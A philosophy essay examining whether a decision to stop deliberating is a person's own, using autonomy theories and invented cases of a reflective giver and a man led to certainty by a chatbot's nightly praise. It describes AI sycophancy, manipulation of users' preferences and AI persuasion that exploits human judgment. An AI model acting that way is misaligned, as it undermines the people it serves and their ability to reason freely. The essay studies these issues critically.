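# Testing whether a decision to stop deliberating is a person's own: autonomy theory, manipulation and AI

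## Why a decision to stop deliberating is hard to judge

Personal autonomy is the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own. Philosophers mostly apply the idea to desires and choices, such as whether a heavy smoker really wants the next cigarette, but it applies just as well to a decision to stop thinking about a question. People often make such decisions, about whether God exists or whether eating meat is wrong, and usually nobody else needs to do anything about it. AI systems change this a little, because a person who talks through a moral question with an AI can also ask it to treat the question as settled, not mention it again, and act on the answer. That request sometimes follows long thought and sometimes results from pressure, manipulation, or an AI's influence on what the person wants. It is unclear whether an outsider can tell which without first deciding whether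 the person got the answer right. Theories of autonomy seem suited to this task, since philosophers developed them to distinguish a person's own desires from implanted ones.

*Closure* here means a decision to stop deliberating about a question and treat it as settled. Two invented examples show why closure is hard to judge.

Mara and Tomas have never met. Both have savings and grown children, and both have come to believe that people with money to spare owe it to strangers in need before their own families. Each types the same instructions to an AI assistant, saying that the moral question is settled, that the assistant must not raise it again, and that it should place their savings in an irrevocable trust for the very poor. In such a trust, a trustee holds the money for a stated purpose and the giver cannot take it back.

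Mara reached the view over years of reading philosophers who defend it and others who think it monstrous, and of arguing with opponents who challenged her hard. Tomas reached it in six weeks of nightly talks with a chatbot that praised it.

Most people will want the assistant to do what Mara asks but hesitate before doing what Tomas asks. Yet their requests match word for word, and so do their answers to the moral question. If the assistant asks whether they are sure, both will say yes and mean it. Any difference between them must lie in how each reached the decision and how each holds it.

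### The vocabulary

A *reflective commitment* is closure that a person reached through their own thinking and endorses. *Manipulated closure* comes from influence that bypassed or exploited the person's judgment. Mara's closure looks like the first and Tomas's like the second, but real cases are less clear than this example. Tomas may have been silently considering the question for twenty years, in which case the chatbot prompted only the last step.

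*Coercion* means getting someone to decide by threat or force, as when a brother stands over Tomas while he types. *Manipulation* bypasses a person's judgment or exploits its weaknesses, often covertly, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. Manipulation makes closure harder to judge than coercion does, because someone who gave in to a threat usually knows it and will probably say so once the threat has gone. If the chatbot manipulated Tomas, he may not know it, and he will sincerely defend his decision to anyone who asks.

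Suppose that before the six weeks Tomas wanted to leave his money to his children, and now he doesn't. That is a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants or values, and it is *AI-induced* if the AI's actions caused it. Showing that they did requires a *baseline*, the course his views would have taken without the chatbot, which nobody has observed. A baseline alone would not show that the chatbot manipulated him, though. Her opponents' arguments helped change what Mara wanted, and nobody would call that manipulation.

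The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides self-rule into the capacity to rule oneself and the ability to deliberate without being manipulated by others. A *procedural test* for self-rule covers only how a person reached a decision and holds it, not what the decision is. A *substantive test* also requires certain contents or conditions, for example that the person has not submitted to someone else's authority.

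The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a problem with adding such requirements. If someone who freely and rationally chooses to live under another's command cannot count as autonomous, then the word applies only to lives that some political or theoretical outlook finds acceptable. Defenders of substantive tests reply that a purely procedural test fails to capture why people value autonomy. The dispute is more acute for decisions to stop deliberating, because telling a machine never to reopen a question is already a small act of submission, at least to one's own past self. A strict enough substantive test would fail Mara as well as Tomas.

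Procedural tests mostly draw on one of two kinds of theory. On a *hierarchical theory*, a person's desire is their own if they endorse it at a higher level, by wanting to be moved by it. Harry Frankfurt, the best-known defender of this view, thought that wholehearted endorsement could properly end reflection. On a *historical theory*, whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it came about. Tomas might pass a hierarchical test and fail a historical one, so the result may depend on which theory the test uses.

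The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes basic autonomy, the minimal standing of a responsible and independent adult, from ideal autonomy, which perhaps nobody attains. Basic autonomy protects people against unchecked paternalism, so any workable account of it has to include most adults. Most adults should likewise be able to pass a test of whether a decision to stop deliberating is their own. If passing required philosophical training and years of free time, the test would license an AI to second-guess nearly everyone.

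### Why anyone wants AI to protect deliberation

The underlying worry is *lock-in*, which means making a set of values or a decision very hard or impossible to revise later. Lock-in can happen in stages. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* describes how a group might at first only secure its own power and later start fixing particular laws or values, so that the point of no return comes well before anyone can make the arrangement permanent. If people may be wrong about what matters, and AI is about to make their present views much easier to entrench, there is a case for continuing to deliberate.

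The most ambitious version of that case is the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity, once safe from extinction and comparable disasters, would work out what is of value before starting irreversible projects such as settling space. *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, lists proposed lengths. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote of centuries or more, Hilary Greaves and colleagues of perhaps tens of thousands of years, and William MacAskill, in 2018, of perhaps a million years.

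MacAskill has since loosened the idea of the long reflection. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), he treats it as one possible form of "viatopia", an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, and adds that with superintelligent help the reflecting might take little calendar time. His provisional list of what such a society needs still includes open options and people able and motivated to reflect on their values. Charbel Raphael has sketched principles for any organisation building superintelligence to sign, including "Protect deliberation" and a ban on irreversible lock-in. For individual users, MacAskill prefers AIs that help people reflect on their own values to AIs that push a moral view, and AIs could be trained to give this help, according to the interview summary *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more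 than you think*.

Mara is a difficulty for all of these proposals because she has reflected. An assistant that keeps reopening the question, or quietly delays the trust, overrides a competent adult on a matter that is hers to decide, and does so in the name of protecting her capacity to decide it. Yet an assistant that simply obeys her will also obey Tomas, and may make the result of manipulation permanent. Respect for the person seems to require opposite things in the two cases, but the assistant receives the same message in both.

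### Christiano and Dai on the value at stake

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, who worked in cryptography before turning to the philosophical side of AI risk, discussed a case almost identical to Tomas's.

Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition, because competition pushes people towards whatever ideologies spread best, whether or not they would believe them on reflection. AI systems that faithfully served their users could compete for them, earning money and keeping them safe, while the users took their time to work out what they wanted. Only then would the users tell the AIs how to use the influence they had built up. Persuasion makes this plan vulnerable, because talking to other people is a critical part of deliberating but also gives them a chance to manipulate. Christiano did not think that making AI do what its user intends would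 solve this problem, and he expected the whole process to be messy.

Dai asked what fraction of the future's potential value people would lose by failing to deliberate correctly. They might never give up a bad idea, or they might be persuaded by bad ideas and then ask their AIs to lock them in. He estimated the loss at easily more than 50 per cent. Christiano estimated a loss of about 10 per cent from "easy" failures, which the wisest people now alive could avoid, and a further 10 per cent from "hard" ones. He thought competitive pressure might halve the easy losses but would do little about most of the hard ones.

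Both men presented their figures as guesses. Christiano called the boundaries of the concept fuzzy. Dai said he had no direct evidence that societies slide backwards permanently, but he cited people close to him who had become certain that the 2020 American election was stolen and whom he had been unable to persuade otherwise. Christiano's lower figure seemed to Dai to require that almost everyone eventually change their minds, and he asked how that would happen.

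The two were closer on closure than their different estimates would imply. Christiano traced the easy 10 per cent mainly to the ability to lock in a poor view rather than to ordinary failures of deliberation, and he counted this among his largest concerns about AI once alignment is solved. He thought totalitarianism was a small part of the risk, and he was unsure that a global democracy would do any better. He leaned towards restrictions, which he called paternalistic, on some kinds of binding commitment that AI would otherwise make easy.

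A restriction of that kind, such as forbidding AI systems to set up irrevocable trusts on moral grounds, would work without anyone having to tell Mara and Tomas apart. It would protect Tomas's savings, but it would also make Mara keep hers against her will. Whether that is acceptable depends a good deal on whether a finer test exists, and Dai was pessimistic about that in the same exchange. He thought a sane civilisation would have many people working out what kinds of behaviour count as manipulation and how to enforce agreements against it, but he believed almost nobody was doing so.

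### Dai and MacAskill, 2025–26

Four years later, more people had at least taken up the subject. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urged the effective altruism movement to work on making the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well broadly, and he included AI persuasion among the neglected problems. Dai replied that defending people against AI-powered persuasion may require solving "metaphilosophy", roughly the question of what makes philosophical reasoning correct, and that this could take decades. He wanted a long pause in AI development to allow time for it.

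MacAskill, who also favours slowing down, objected to treating the problem as either solved or unsolved. He argued that extra time has diminishing returns, so extending a period of very rapid AI progress from six months to a year gains at least as much as extending it from one decade to two, and is far easier to achieve. Meanwhile, people can start using AI on these problems early and tackle the worst outcomes first. One of his examples was an extremely partisan AI adviser that reinforces its user's existing worldview, which fairly describes Tomas's chatbot.

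Dai answered that human judgment is the only available measure of progress in philosophy, and that gaming that judgment may be easier for an AI than making progress. He has made the same point about individuals, arguing that AIs may get better at persuading people that their own bad ideas are good than at finding better ones. He already sees this in reports of "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to agree with and flatter their users, and of "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that grow in conversation with a chatbot. Those reports make Tomas a realistic figure, but they don't establish how many people like him there are or how many go on to ask for closure.

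In his viatopia essay, MacAskill hoped for collective deliberation in which better arguments win out over time. Dai pointed out in a January 2026 comment on the essay that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thought the vast majority of people lack both the cognitive capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values, and that AI would probably make things worse or not improve them enough. He added that morality is in large part a status game that people cannot easily admit to playing. This is a reason to expect requests like Tomas's, because publicly refusing ever to reconsider can be a good way to show loyalty to a cause.

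Dai's objection applies to procedural tests as well as to viatopia. Judging that Mara deliberated well and Tomas badly requires a standard of good deliberation, and if people disagree about that standard as much as they do about morals, the test is less neutral than it seems. This problem may not be fatal, because people who agree on little else could still agree that six weeks of praise is a poor way to find out whether one is right.

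The collective version of the question is whether humanity should hand its most important decisions over to AI. Speakers on a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, discussed whether such a handover should be reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast".

### The case for declining to reflect further

Dai's fears are most compelling if further reflection, done properly, would lead people to a particular answer. Lukas Gloor, who has written at length about whether objective moral truths exist, thinks that for many questions it would not.

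Gloor distinguishes two things that people conflate when they talk about "reflection". A *reflection environment* is the set of options a person has while thinking, such as free time, books, an AI assistant or the chance to try things out. A *reflection strategy* is how the person uses those options, including which questions they ask and when they conclude. Strategies range from conservative, where a person guards convictions they already hold, to open-minded, where they learn as much as possible and put off forming convictions. Gloor thinks the extremes are a mistake for nearly everybody, but no point in between is best for everybody. A person following a purely open-minded strategy cannot finish, because to reach a result they have to start guarding some conviction.

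Gloor doubts that there is one set of moral truths for everyone to find. If there were, the obvious time to stop deliberating would be when one sees them. An idea such as "doing good impartially" allows several defensible readings, and the same person might settle on different ones if they reflected twice under slightly different conditions. If so, some of what people call finding their values is closer to making them. Putting off the decision is also a choice, because a person who defers to a future process of reflection has already decided to trust it over their present convictions. Gloor has suggested that Dai may be mistaking indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning for uncertainty about a question that has an answer. Dai grants that there may be no right way to do philosophy, and wishes more people would study that possibility.

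Some sceptics regard "reflection" as a feel-good word with no shared meaning. People say they would accept any process that extended their values without deceiving them, but these sceptics doubt that non-deceptive processes form a natural class. They think some arbitrary choice is unavoidable. If they are right, the line between persuasion and manipulation will also be partly arbitrary, which weakens the hope that an AI could simply detect it.

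All this makes a good defence of Mara. She knows the alternatives, knows that thoughtful people hold them, and has chosen. Nobody can point to a procedure she was obliged to continue. The defence fits Tomas much less well because Gloor finds early conviction unobjectionable in someone who clearly grasps the options and what they imply, but recommends open-minded reflection for someone whose grasp is incomplete. Tomas's strategy was to stop when he felt sure, and he was using a chatbot whose praise made him feel sure. So one can criticise his decision to stop without believing that there is a correct moral answer or a correct length of time to think.

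Gloor also hints at how to look for the fault. He argues that having partly undefined values is a problem only if the person would reflect differently after noticing premises they had unknowingly relied on. Tomas was presumably relying on the premise that the chatbot praised his answer because the answer was good. Without taking any view on what he owes to strangers, we can ask whether he would reflect differently if he learned that the chatbot would have praised the opposite answer just as warmly.

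### Two features of closure

All deliberation has to end somewhere. Dai describes philosophical argument as an exponentially growing tree of arguments, counterarguments and replies, with no way of knowing how much of it one must explore to solve a problem. He also observes that philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. Whole civilisations face the same difficulty. Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, whose criticism the EA Forum entry reports, object that making humanity safe enough for a long reflection would itself require large, irreversible decisions, for example about global governance or space, which the reflection was supposed to discuss first. A test that treated stopping as a sign of a problem would therefore flag everyone. Stopping does not by itself prove that anything is wrong with a person's decision, and neither does leaving objections unanswered,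 as Mara did with many.

Closure also removes the process that would reveal a mistake. If the chatbot had only talked Tomas into an opinion, a friend might talk him out of it next month, and the money would still be in his account. The instruction never to raise the matter removes one source of second thoughts, though his friends can still bring it up. The trust goes further, because he may still have second thoughts but can no longer act on them. Christiano was relatively optimistic because he assumed people could change their minds, and in Dai's darkest case people have arranged things so that they won't.

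An observer can test most decisions by waiting to see whether the person still holds to them after time and contrary argument. After a decision to stop deliberating, this test does not distinguish Mara from Tomas. We would expect Mara to remain steady because she has thought the question through, but we would expect the same of Tomas because he has shut out one of the voices that might make him reconsider. The obvious remedy is for the assistant to ask Tomas again in a year, but he has told it not to.

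## Whether the person stands behind the decision to stop

An assistant that cannot wait a year to see what happens can still examine a person's present attitude to the decision. On a hierarchical theory, all that matters is whether Mara and Tomas each want, today, to be moved by the desire to stop thinking. Such a test would be practical for an assistant, which can ask about present attitudes in a few minutes but knows their histories only from what they choose to tell it.

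### Three addicts

Frankfurt set out the theory in a 1971 essay, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) alongside his own attack on it. Wanting a drug is a first-order desire, and wanting to want it is a second-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving in order to understand them, though he has no wish to take the drug. Someone has a *second-order volition* when they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. Frankfurt thought that having such volitions is what makes someone a person, and he called a creature without them a *wanton*. A wanton may be clever about getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

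He then imagined three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving, fights it and always loses. He wants the drug and also wants to refrain, and his second-order volition is for the desire to refrain to win, so he can sensibly complain that a force other than his own made him take the drug. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires but doesn't care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if the craving faded he would try to bring it back. Frankfurt denied that the willing addict's will is free, since he couldn't have done otherwise. But Frankfurt held that this addict still takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him.

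That last verdict is odd, and Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, traced the oddity to two ideas of freedom that the essay conflates. The more demanding idea is that people are free if they have the will they want and could have had a different one. The weaker idea is that having the will they want is enough. Frankfurt called only the more demanding idea "freedom of the will", but his later work, as Rostbøll reads it, keeps only the weaker one. The difference matters in practice for closure, because someone who is content to have stopped thinking, but could not start again if they tried, is free only on the weaker idea.

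### The desire to stop

In Mara's case, the desire being tested is her desire to stop thinking about what she owes to strangers. It usually conflicts with a desire to go over the whole question once more.

Suppose a man flinches and changes the channel whenever money and poverty come up. He despises himself a little for it, because he thinks he ought to face the question. Like the unwilling addict, he is moved by a desire he doesn't want to be moved by. His stopping isn't his own even though nobody has manipulated him, so an assistant that looked only for manipulators would miss the problem. Suppose another man thought about poverty a good deal one winter, then lost interest, and has no view on whether he should have. On this question he is a wanton, and what happened to him hardly counts as a decision.

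Mara wants the desire to stop to win, including on evenings when the old arguments tempt her back. Her instruction never to raise the matter looked earlier like a worrying sign. On Frankfurt's theory it looks more like proof of endorsement, since it is just what the willing addict does when he takes steps to keep his craving alive. (Tomas gave the same instruction, of course.)

The theory also distinguishes endorsing a moral view from endorsing an end to thinking about it. Either attitude can occur without the other. A convinced Christian may want to go on reading atheists for the rest of her life, and a man who has never worked out whether he was right to leave his first wife may sensibly want to stop thinking about it. So if the assistant wants to know whether Mara's closure is her own, it would learn more by asking whether she is glad to be done with the question than by asking "Are you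 sure?"

Frankfurt's second-order volitions needn't express a moral judgment, and a person may form one capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. These weak requirements keep the test neutral about content and let nearly every adult pass, but they also mean that passing may not show much.

### The regress

People can also have conflicting second-order desires. Mara might want her wish to stop deliberating to prevail, but also want to be someone who never stops questioning. Frankfurt saw that she could then form a third-order desire about which of these to side with, and a fourth-order desire about that, until common sense and fatigue stopped her. He proposed in 1971 that the regress ends when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, because she thereby decides that no further question remains at any level.

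Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. He asked why a person who can be a wanton about first-order desires couldn't also be one about second-order desires. He also argued that calling the commitment decisive doesn't help if it means only that the person refuses to go up another level, because that refusal is arbitrary.

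Watson proposed replacing higher-order desires with values. A person's values are roughly what they would defend as good or worth doing when they are calm and not deceiving themselves. Values mostly concern courses of action, and people ask what is worth doing far more often than they ask which desires they would like to be moved by. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child without valuing the child's death at all, which explains why the urge isn't really hers without appealing to higher-order desires. Watson also described desires that affect a person's judgment only while they last. Some decisions to stop deliberating fit this description, such as a resolution made at midnight after a row. An assistant could catch many such cases by waiting until morning, but Tomas has already had forty-odd mornings to reconsider.

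The objection is especially damaging when the desire being tested is a desire to stop deliberating. Frankfurt's stopping point, the decision that no further question remains, is itself a form of closure, though about one's own desires rather than about strangers. So an assistant that wants to certify that Mara's closure is hers must rely on a higher-order closure, which is open to the same doubt. If stopping by decision is arbitrary at the higher level, it is hard to see why it would be less arbitrary at the lower one. But if Frankfurt could explain how a person can stop moving to higher-order desires without being arbitrary, he would have explained what makes an end to reflection a person's own.

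### Checking a sum

He tried to do so in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987). He first conceded that a desire does not have authority merely because it is higher-order, then used an example from arithmetic.

Someone who adds up a column of figures can check the answer by adding again, then check that result, and so on without end. Mathematics doesn't fix how many checks are enough, yet people stop, and nobody thinks them capricious. Frankfurt's explanation, quoted in Peeters (2016), *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, is that the sequence can end without arbitrariness once there is no conflict, meaning that the results so far agree and the person has no reason to expect further results to disagree. The person can then adopt the answer without reservation, which for Frankfurt means believing that no further accurate inquiry would require a change of mind. The commitment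 "resounds" through the higher levels only in the sense that the person expects every further check to confirm it. Further checking would be pointless, so the decision to stop doesn't need separate approval at a higher level.

Frankfurt applied this to desires. A person who decides in this way for one desire over another makes that desire fully their own, and in doing so partly makes themselves who they are.

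Frankfurt meant this to repair his theory of the will, but it is also a theory of when ending reflection is one's own act. A pupil who hands in a sum because the bell has rung has stopped without committing to anything. A bookkeeper who stops because he is afraid of what the next check will show is worse off, since he expects conflict and is avoiding it. Mara stops because she expects to find nothing that would change her mind. This suggests that an assistant could ask her what she thinks would happen if she went on, a question the bookkeeper could not answer comfortably.

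Richard Holton (2009), in *Identification*, a set of lecture notes on Frankfurt, thinks Frankfurt demands too much confidence from a person who decides to stop deliberating. She can decide that no more checking is warranted while accepting that she may later have reason to revise her answer, and perhaps the decision to stop checking as well. This seems right, and it helps Mara, who has left many objections unanswered and would be foolish to claim that nothing could change her mind. It helps her even more if Gloor is right that the same careful person might reach different values by reflecting twice, because then she cannot honestly expect to reach the same values each time she starts over.

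Holton also doubts that doing sums is a good model for resolving conflicts of desire. Repeated additions agree because there is a right answer. Someone who sides with one desire against another embraces the first and banishes the second, and it isn't obvious that further inquiry has any role in confirming that choice. Deciding doesn't even guarantee consistency, since a person could decisively choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A. Moral closure is partly a matter of finding out and partly a matter of taking sides, so how well the analogy with sums works for Mara depends on how much of each her question involves.

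Adrian Piper makes a more basic objection in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, that whether any questions remain "is not a matter one can simply decide". An unresolved matter will go on raising questions for a discerning observer, however decisive the person feels, and running out of stamina gives no authority to the point where the person happened to stop. Piper was criticizing Frankfurt's 1971 essay, but *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, extends the criticism to Frankfurt's later writing on wholeheartedness. In that later writing, Frankfurt said that the possibility of error makes a wholehearted commitment risky but not unjustified. Piper answers that someone who fully expects never to revise a commitment has not taken that risk into account, and so is not justified in making the commitment.

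Frankfurt could fairly reply that Piper has changed the subject from whether a commitment is someone's own to whether it is well founded. Adults make badly founded decisions of their own every day. But the objection does show a weakness in the sum analogy, which depends on the person's belief that accurate inquiry would turn up nothing new. A person can sincerely hold this belief when it is false. Tomas, for example, has checked his answer every night for six weeks and got the same result each time because he used the same faulty calculator.

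Requiring the belief to be true would make the test stricter, and Tomas might then fail it. But to fail him, the assistant would have to know what accurate inquiry into the ethics of giving would lead him to conclude, and an assistant that claims to know this is taking the content of his decision into account.

### Having no wish to change

Frankfurt became unhappy with the emphasis on decision because people sometimes make decisions without identifying with them, a point Rostbøll credits to the philosopher Michael Bratman. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt therefore replaced decision with satisfaction. A person is satisfied, in his sense, when their whole psychic system has no tendency or inclination to change its condition. They don't have to believe that things are good, feel approval, or intend to leave things alone. They may even know that their condition could be improved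 without any sacrifice, and not care.

This ends the regress. Someone can ask what stands behind Mara's decision to stop, but merely lacking any pull towards reopening the question is not another act that they can ask this about. An assistant can also get some evidence of satisfaction from behaviour, because people who are not satisfied tend to return to the question. For example, Tomas is probably not at peace with his decision if he announces every few days, unprompted, that he is completely at peace with it.

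However, many unhappy conditions look the same. Peeters notes that a person might have no inclination to change because of depression, boredom or resignation. A father worn out by a year of family argument about the will may say he doesn't want to hear about it again, and mean it. He has no tendency to reopen the matter because he has no energy for anything.

Frankfurt had foreseen something like this and added that the absence must be reflective, meaning that it has to come from the person's understanding and evaluation of how things are with them. Rostbøll argues that satisfaction cannot be both a mere absence and reflective. If it needs no attitude at all, the satisfied person is hard to tell from the wanton, who doesn't care either. If it needs an evaluation, the person is taking a stance again, and Watson can ask what gives that stance its authority. This argument may be a little too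 quick, since someone can look over their life, find nothing they want to change, and stop there without evaluating the evaluation. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a later reappraisal, holds that critics have often missed Frankfurt's aim, which was to describe how people avoid being passive in what they care about. But the definition, taken by itself, would still count the exhausted father as satisfied.

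Rostbøll's more serious point is about where the satisfaction comes from. The willing addict believes he takes the drug because he wants to, but he may have come to want it only because he couldn't stop. If so, his endorsement has adapted to the craving, and his addiction has produced the harmony between his levels of desire. One can't discover this by looking at the harmony alone. Rostbøll concludes that satisfaction may be necessary for freedom but is not enough, and that one also needs to know how the person came to be satisfied.

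To fill the gap, he borrows a list of conditions from the philosopher Richard Double: self-knowledge, a readiness to examine one's beliefs and desires critically, enough intelligence to see contradictions among them, the power to act on what one concludes, and a single agent to whom all of this applies. An assistant could explore some of these in conversation, for example by asking Tomas to set out the case against his view and seeing how he copes. Self-knowledge is harder to explore, because Tomas thinks the arguments persuaded him. If the praise persuaded him instead, he has a false belief about his own mind, and nothing in his present attitudes will correct it.

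### Velleman on banished doubts

Rostbøll worried that endorsement might be the product of something else. In *Self to Self*, J. David Velleman (2020) suspects that endorsement can be a way of hiding things from oneself, even when nobody else is involved.

Velleman's main example is a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Frankfurt advises a person in such a conflict to side with one desire and treat the other as an outlaw, which may still be present but is no longer part of them. Velleman observes that this is close to what made the Rat Man ill. The Rat Man acknowledged his love but insisted that his hostile thoughts were foreign to him, and because the two feelings never mixed, the hatred kept its full strength. Velleman thinks he would have done better to accept his ambivalence. Peeters reports Frankfurt's reply that repression hides a desire from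 consciousness and identification does not. Velleman had allowed for that difference, but doubted that consciously rejecting the hatred would have been much healthier.

Velleman thinks identification seems so attractive because the ordinary meaning of the word misleads people. To identify with someone usually means to imagine being them. When people identify with one of their own motives in this sense, they imagine being that motive and nothing else, like Sartre's café waiter, who plays at being only a waiter. Velleman doesn't claim that Frankfurt meant this. He thinks it is what readers recognise in themselves when Frankfurt's description seems right to them, and he calls it self-deception.

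Closure is often like this. Suppose Tomas still feels a tug when he thinks of his daughter's rent, and says that this is just the old selfish Tomas talking. By Frankfurt's standard he has done well, because he has picked a side and disowned the other, but by Velleman's this is the best evidence so far that something is wrong. Mara, asked the same thing, might say that she minds a good deal about what her children won't get and has decided anyway. She still treats the losing consideration as her own. Checking whether a person does this seems to measure something real about closure, though it will sometimes give the wrong result, because some people simply have few doubts.

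Another of Velleman's examples concerns people who refuse to reopen a question at all. A colleague told him that fundamentalist Christian students found a class on same-sex marriage threatening to their identities. In his later work Frankfurt held that what a person cannot bring themselves to will, and cannot wish to be able to will, defines who they are. (*Harry Frankfurt on Identification and Identity* (Enríquez, 2017) describes Frankfurt's gradual shift from acts that people control at will to necessities that they hardly control, though they still impose them on themselves.) On that view, a student who changed their mind would cease to be the same person, so refusing to listen would be self-preservation. Velleman replies that the students would still be the same people and would lose only their picture of themselves, until they formed a new one. He thinks some resistance to such an upheaval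 is reasonable, but much less than would be justified to stay alive.

People often give "I wouldn't be me if I reconsidered this" as a reason to stop deliberating. On Velleman's view, that reason carries some weight, but not much. His view also implies that if Mara changes her mind in ten years and regrets the trust, she will still be Mara, and her regret will be as much her own as her decision is now.

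### Resolve and stubbornness

Frankfurt, Watson and their critics mostly examine a person at a single moment, but closure is meant to last. Bratman and Holton have written about what makes it reasonable to leave a decision alone over time. They start from the fact that people have limited time and attention and cannot reopen everything, rather than from the structure of the will.

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman holds that intending to do something involves treating it as settled to some degree. Once I have decided to spend August in Lisbon, I look for flights and stop comparing Lisbon with Rome. Reconsidering would take time, upset other plans I have built on this one and let down anyone relying on me. Usually I don't decide against reconsidering, because the question doesn't come up. Bratman considers this kind of non-reconsideration reasonable if it comes from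 general habits of reopening decisions or leaving them closed that are reasonable for the person to have. Someone can therefore be reasonable in sticking to a plan even when a second look would have led to a better one. A resolute person differs from a stubborn one in being ready to reconsider when something turns up that plainly justifies it, such as a hurricane warning for Lisbon.

Bratman later applied the same ideas to Frankfurt's problem. He suggested that some attitudes speak for a person because of their role over time, not because they are of a higher order. His central case is a policy about which desires to count as reasons when deliberating. Mara, for example, might have a policy of giving no weight to her neighbours' opinions when she thinks about money. Such a policy connects what she did last year with what she plans for next year, and so helps to make hers a single continuing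 life. Bratman also kept a modest version of satisfaction, requiring that the policy not conflict with the person's other policies of this sort. His account answers Watson better than Frankfurt's does, because a policy that organises years of someone's conduct is more than just another desire. It helps less with Tomas, because although six weeks is a short time for his policy to have organised anything, in two years it will have organised as much as Mara's.

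Bratman illustrates temptation with a pianist who dines with a friend before each evening's performance. Every night the friend offers a second glass of wine, and at that moment the pianist would rather drink it, even though the playing would suffer. Bratman thinks it can be rational to stick to the earlier plan of refusing, partly because the pianist will later be glad to have refused or sorry to have given in. Anticipated regret is a good test of a plan about wine, but a weaker test of a decision to stop deliberating, because the person has arranged matters so that thoughts that might cause regret are less likely to come up.

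Holton's account, in his 2009 book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, fits closure more closely. For Holton, a resolution is an intention formed partly to withstand contrary inclinations that the person expects to have. A smoker who resolves to quit knows that he will want a cigarette at next week's party, and he may also know that he'll come to believe one won't hurt. Temptation tends to shift judgment as well as desire, so the party is a bad place to reconsider. Holton describes weakness of will as being too ready to revise a resolution. It is reasonable to leave a resolution closed when faced with the temptation it was meant to defeat, or when one's judgment is likely to be worse than when one made it. It is reasonable to reopen it when the reasons for making it have gone or it no longer serves its purpose, and refusing to then is stubbornness. Holton also distinguishes reconsidering a resolution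 from merely recalling it and the reasons for it. Recalling them can strengthen the resolution.

An assistant can ask what the decision to stop deliberating is meant to protect against. If Mara expects to weaken when her son needs a deposit for a flat, and wants to hold firm then, she has made a resolution in Holton's sense, and the assistant can respect it without much worry. But the instruction never to raise the matter again also excludes things that are not temptations, such as news that the trust's money is doing harm. Someone showing resolve should be able to say what would be a reason to reopen the question, and Mara probably can. If a person can think of no such reason, neither Bratman nor Holton gives much support to calling the decision resolve.

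The weak point in Holton's rule is that the person making the resolution also decides what counts as a temptation. Religious sects have long taught their members to regard doubts as temptations. If the chatbot has told Tomas that his friends' objections are tests of his commitment, he can refuse to listen to them, feel stronger for it, and still be following Holton's rule exactly.

### How Mara and Tomas do

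Mara passes the test because she wants to act on her desire to stop, expects no surprises from further thought, has no inclination to go back, and acknowledges what she gives up by stopping. If she failed, hardly anyone could pass. To its credit, the theory explains why her decision deserves respect without relying on whether she is right about strangers.

Whether Tomas stands behind his decision to stop depends on how skilfully the chatbot influenced him. If it wore him down, he may wish he could think about the question again but feel unable to, which makes him an unwilling closer. If he is giving in to a threat from his brother, he would rather not be moved by fear. Crude pressure tends to make people act on motives they don't want to be moved by, and the hierarchical test is good at detecting this conflict. An assistant that finds it has a strong reason not to set up an irrevocable trust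 that day.

But suppose the chatbot manipulated Tomas skilfully. Then he wants to stop and is glad that he wants to. He has checked his reasons nightly and found no conflict. He feels no pull towards his old view, or has learned to mention it with a rueful smile. An assistant could ask him every question it can draw from Frankfurt, and he would sincerely give the answers that count the decision as his own. Experiments suggest that people will even defend choices they never made. People go back on decisions they don't stand behind, so anyone who wants another person to stop deliberating for good has a motive to make them endorse stopping, and Tomas will do better on the test if he was manipulated well.

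Frankfurt knew this and accepted it. In a footnote to the 1971 essay, he supposed that somebody had deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. He concluded that both may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same lamp at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. By the same reasoning, Tomas's decision is his own, and whoever built the chatbot may also be to blame for it. This is a defensible view about blame, but it doesn't much help an assistant decide whether to move Tomas's savings beyond his reach.

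In his introduction to the anthology, Watson instead wrote that Frankfurt's distinctions explain what is wrong with compulsive desires but don't address where second-order attitudes come from, and that brainwashing seems to need a different treatment. His example was the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World*, who are conditioned from birth to like their lot and might well have second-order volitions that work perfectly. He added in a note that the same point applies to his own theory, since people can acquire values through conditioning as easily as desires.

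## How the decision to stop came about

Gerald Dworkin, who built on Frankfurt's model, saw that a person's endorsement can be produced by someone else. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and this identification meets certain procedural constraints. He called the second requirement *procedural independence*. It rules out influences that make the identification "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Manipulation and deception are the obvious examples.

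If the chatbot's flattery made Tomas glad to have stopped, then on Dworkin's view his gladness doesn't show that the decision was his own. But autonomy can't require freedom from all outside influence, because, as Vice points out, everyone begins adult life with desires they didn't choose, so nobody would be autonomous. Dworkin himself said that a principled way to tell influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them was missing, and later historical theories are mostly attempts to provide one.

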